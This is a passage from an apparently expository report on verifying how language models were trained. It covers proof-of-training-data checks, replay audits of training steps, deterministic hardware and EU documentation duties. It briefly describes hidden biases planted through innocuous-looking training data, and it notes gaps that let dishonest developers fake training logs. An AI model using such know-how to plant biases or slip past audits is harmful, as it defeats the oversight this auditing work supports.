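Nautiyal's study illustrates why it helps to decide in advance what counts as inconclusive. Nautiyal had decided to treat any 95% interval wider than 0.15 as inconclusive. On one seed, the interval for the gradient-direction score's AUC ran from 0.548 to 0.700, a width of 0.152, so the result was inconclusive even though the whole interval was above 0.5. The apparent success then disappeared on new answers from the same model.

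Using several attribution methods also helps if the auditor names the main one beforehand and reports the results of all of them. Deciding by majority vote would be a mistake, because three gradient methods may share the same error.

Auditors can test how reliable the whole procedure is by using planted behaviors. A colleague adds entries that teach the model a known habit, and the auditor looks for the cause without knowing which entries they are. Some trials should have no cause in the log, so that the colleague can count false alarms. Suppose the auditor finds the cause in 9 of 10 trials that have one, and wrongly names a cause in 2 of 10 trials that don't. If a real log has a 50% chance of containing a findable cause, that probability rises to 82% when the auditor names one. If the initial chance is 10%, it rises to 33%.

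The planted habit should resemble the behavior under audit, so a made-up word like Nautiyal's would be a poor stand-in for flattery.

### Checking that the log belongs to the model

A dishonest developer could give an outside auditor a log that the model never trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model's weights. The developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints.

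The verifier retrains a few segments of the run. For each one, the verifier starts from the checkpoint θ(i−1), trains on the listed data, and compares the result θ̂(i) with the developer's next checkpoint θ(i):

error = ‖θ̂(i) − θ(i)‖ / ½(‖θ̂(i) − θ(i−1)‖ + ‖θ(i) − θ(i−1)‖)

If both versions moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

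Retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so Choi and colleagues check the rest with a cheaper test. It relies on the fact that models briefly memorize what they have just trained on. For a text d,

memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, average memorization was highest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the text. The verifier can use this to estimate the largest share of a segment that the developer might have skipped. The verifier finds the increase in memorization that 10% of unseen texts fall below. If only 3% of the segment's texts fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 3/10 of the segment.

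The developer also has to commit to the seed and data order before training. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could start from weights close to the finished model, or invent data whose gradients lead to those weights. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to training compute. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks will almost certainly miss a false log that differs from the true one in only a few data points, so passing them gives little assurance about entry 4,127.

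A more serious gap is that replaying the training doesn't test the critique logs if the developer trained only on revisions. The developer could replace all 20,000 critiques with wiser ones after training, and every replayed segment would still match. To check the critiques, the verifier can rerun the original reviser with each recorded critique and seed, and see whether it produces the recorded revision. The developer can also give an outsider a hash of each critique as soon as the critic writes it, which would expose later changes.

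Xia and colleagues designed an audit for companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company seals a record of every training step with hashes, and only then does the auditor draw random steps to replay. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor rejected a run after reaching a step with a reported weight change of zero, because the replay gave about 0.085. If k of N steps are false and the auditor draws s steps, the chance of drawing at least one false step is

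1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 10 draws from 200 steps, the chance is 41% for ten false steps and 5% for one.

Xia and colleagues also tried drawing more often from steps with unusual losses or weight changes. When the false steps had a wrongly raised learning rate, this cut the audit's running time by 49% or 67%, depending on how many steps were false. The audit took 38% longer for skipped updates, which usually looked ordinary. They decided how many draws each audit needed using the known locations of the false steps, which a real auditor would not have.

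### Hardware that gives different answers

Replaying a training run faithfully may still not reproduce its results exactly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts, and different processor models combine those parts in different orders.

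Choi and colleagues' tolerance allows for these differences, but a dishonest developer could hide small deliberate changes within it. Xia and colleagues require an exact match. They reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only on matching hardware and software. Their method made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, almost entirely because of the operations that fix the order of calculation. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

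In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made every calculation run in the same order on ordinary processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Apple chips. Anyone can replay a single step of their model's pretraining on one machine and compare it bit for bit, so a large group of volunteers could check the whole run by dividing up the steps. Training this way took about five times as much compute as an optimized version. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) instead worked out how NVIDIA graphics processors round numbers. An auditor can then reproduce those processors' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, though a training step also includes other operations.

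An exact replay confirms that the recorded training took place, but it provides no counterfactual because it repeats the run unchanged. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, training on lists of numbers made a model favor owls, yet a person could read every list without noticing the bias. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

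Most of these methods also require the verifier to see the data and the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could remove that requirement. In one such system, ZkAudit, a developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and then answers auditors' questions about both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this work as only beginning to produce prototypes.

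### What the rules require

The EU has the most detailed documentation duties. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent companies its first formal requests on August 24.

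The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers to document their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin and selection of their data. For models that pose systemic risks, they must also describe any "alignment and fine-tuning" in detail. A developer could meet these duties by describing the critique stage and its purpose, without testing whether it worked.

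The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for design choices. The sample answer describes training on human preferences "to align the model with human values", which is an aim rather than a result. The form covers models that generate synthetic data, so a developer would probably have to mention the reviser. It has no fields for critiques, seeds, checkpoints or reward model versions.

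Under the EU Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, developers keep this documentation for ten years after the model's release and protect it from unintended changes. The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work. That might include a critique log, but the chapter doesn't require developers to keep one.

The EU Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, comes closest to requiring developers to establish causes. After a serious incident, they must report a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, which could include training data. But they only have to report to the best of their knowledge, and the chapter sets no standard of proof for the analysis. Its definitions of internal validity and reproducibility, which give examples such as large samples and controls for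 confounding variables, apply only to model evaluations. So neither the Act's documentation duties nor the code requires causal evidence about training.

In the United States, the rules are still being developed. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes auditors who would verify safety protocols and legal compliance. Such an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its critique procedure without finding out whether the procedure had any effect. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the three companies reportedly plan a standards body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would come too late without independent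 verification and records made at the time. No auditing standard adopted in 2026 appears to require evidence of the effects of a particular part of training.

### Whether causes are worth the cost

Regulators may be right to concentrate on behavior. If a model praises 10% of unsound plans, its users get the same bad advice whatever the cause. Behavioral tests also work on models whose training nobody recorded. For deciding whether to release a model, running more test prompts may be a better use of extra computing power than finding causes.

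Behavioral tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Choi and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities can remain hidden from such tests, and that auditors who know the training data can choose better tests. A developer who doesn't know why a model flatters people may also change the wrong part of its training when trying to fix it. If a developer tells customers or regulators that written critiques made a model candid, tests of the finished model alone can't support that causal claim.

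More specific claims take more compute to test. If runs differ by 3 points (s), the formula n = 16 · (s/δ)² gives the number of runs per arm needed to detect an effect of δ points. For a 20-point effect of the whole critique stage, it gives less than one, so three runs to estimate the variation would be plenty. A 4-point effect of the critiques' content takes about 9 runs per arm. If each run uses 8 GPU-hours for training and 40 for generating new data, two arms would take 864 GPU-hours. Confirming the 0.003-point effect of critique 4,127 would take 16 million runs per arm. A developer who advertises a critique method can therefore feasibly test the first two claims on a small model, but claims about single entries will nearly always remain estimates.

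Developers need to keep training records before anyone claims that a critique changed a model's behavior. The EU Code of Practice gives a similar reason for documenting information before incidents occur, which is that the information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of one. A developer can retrain a model years later if the records still exist, but can't recover critiques or optimizer states that have been deleted.
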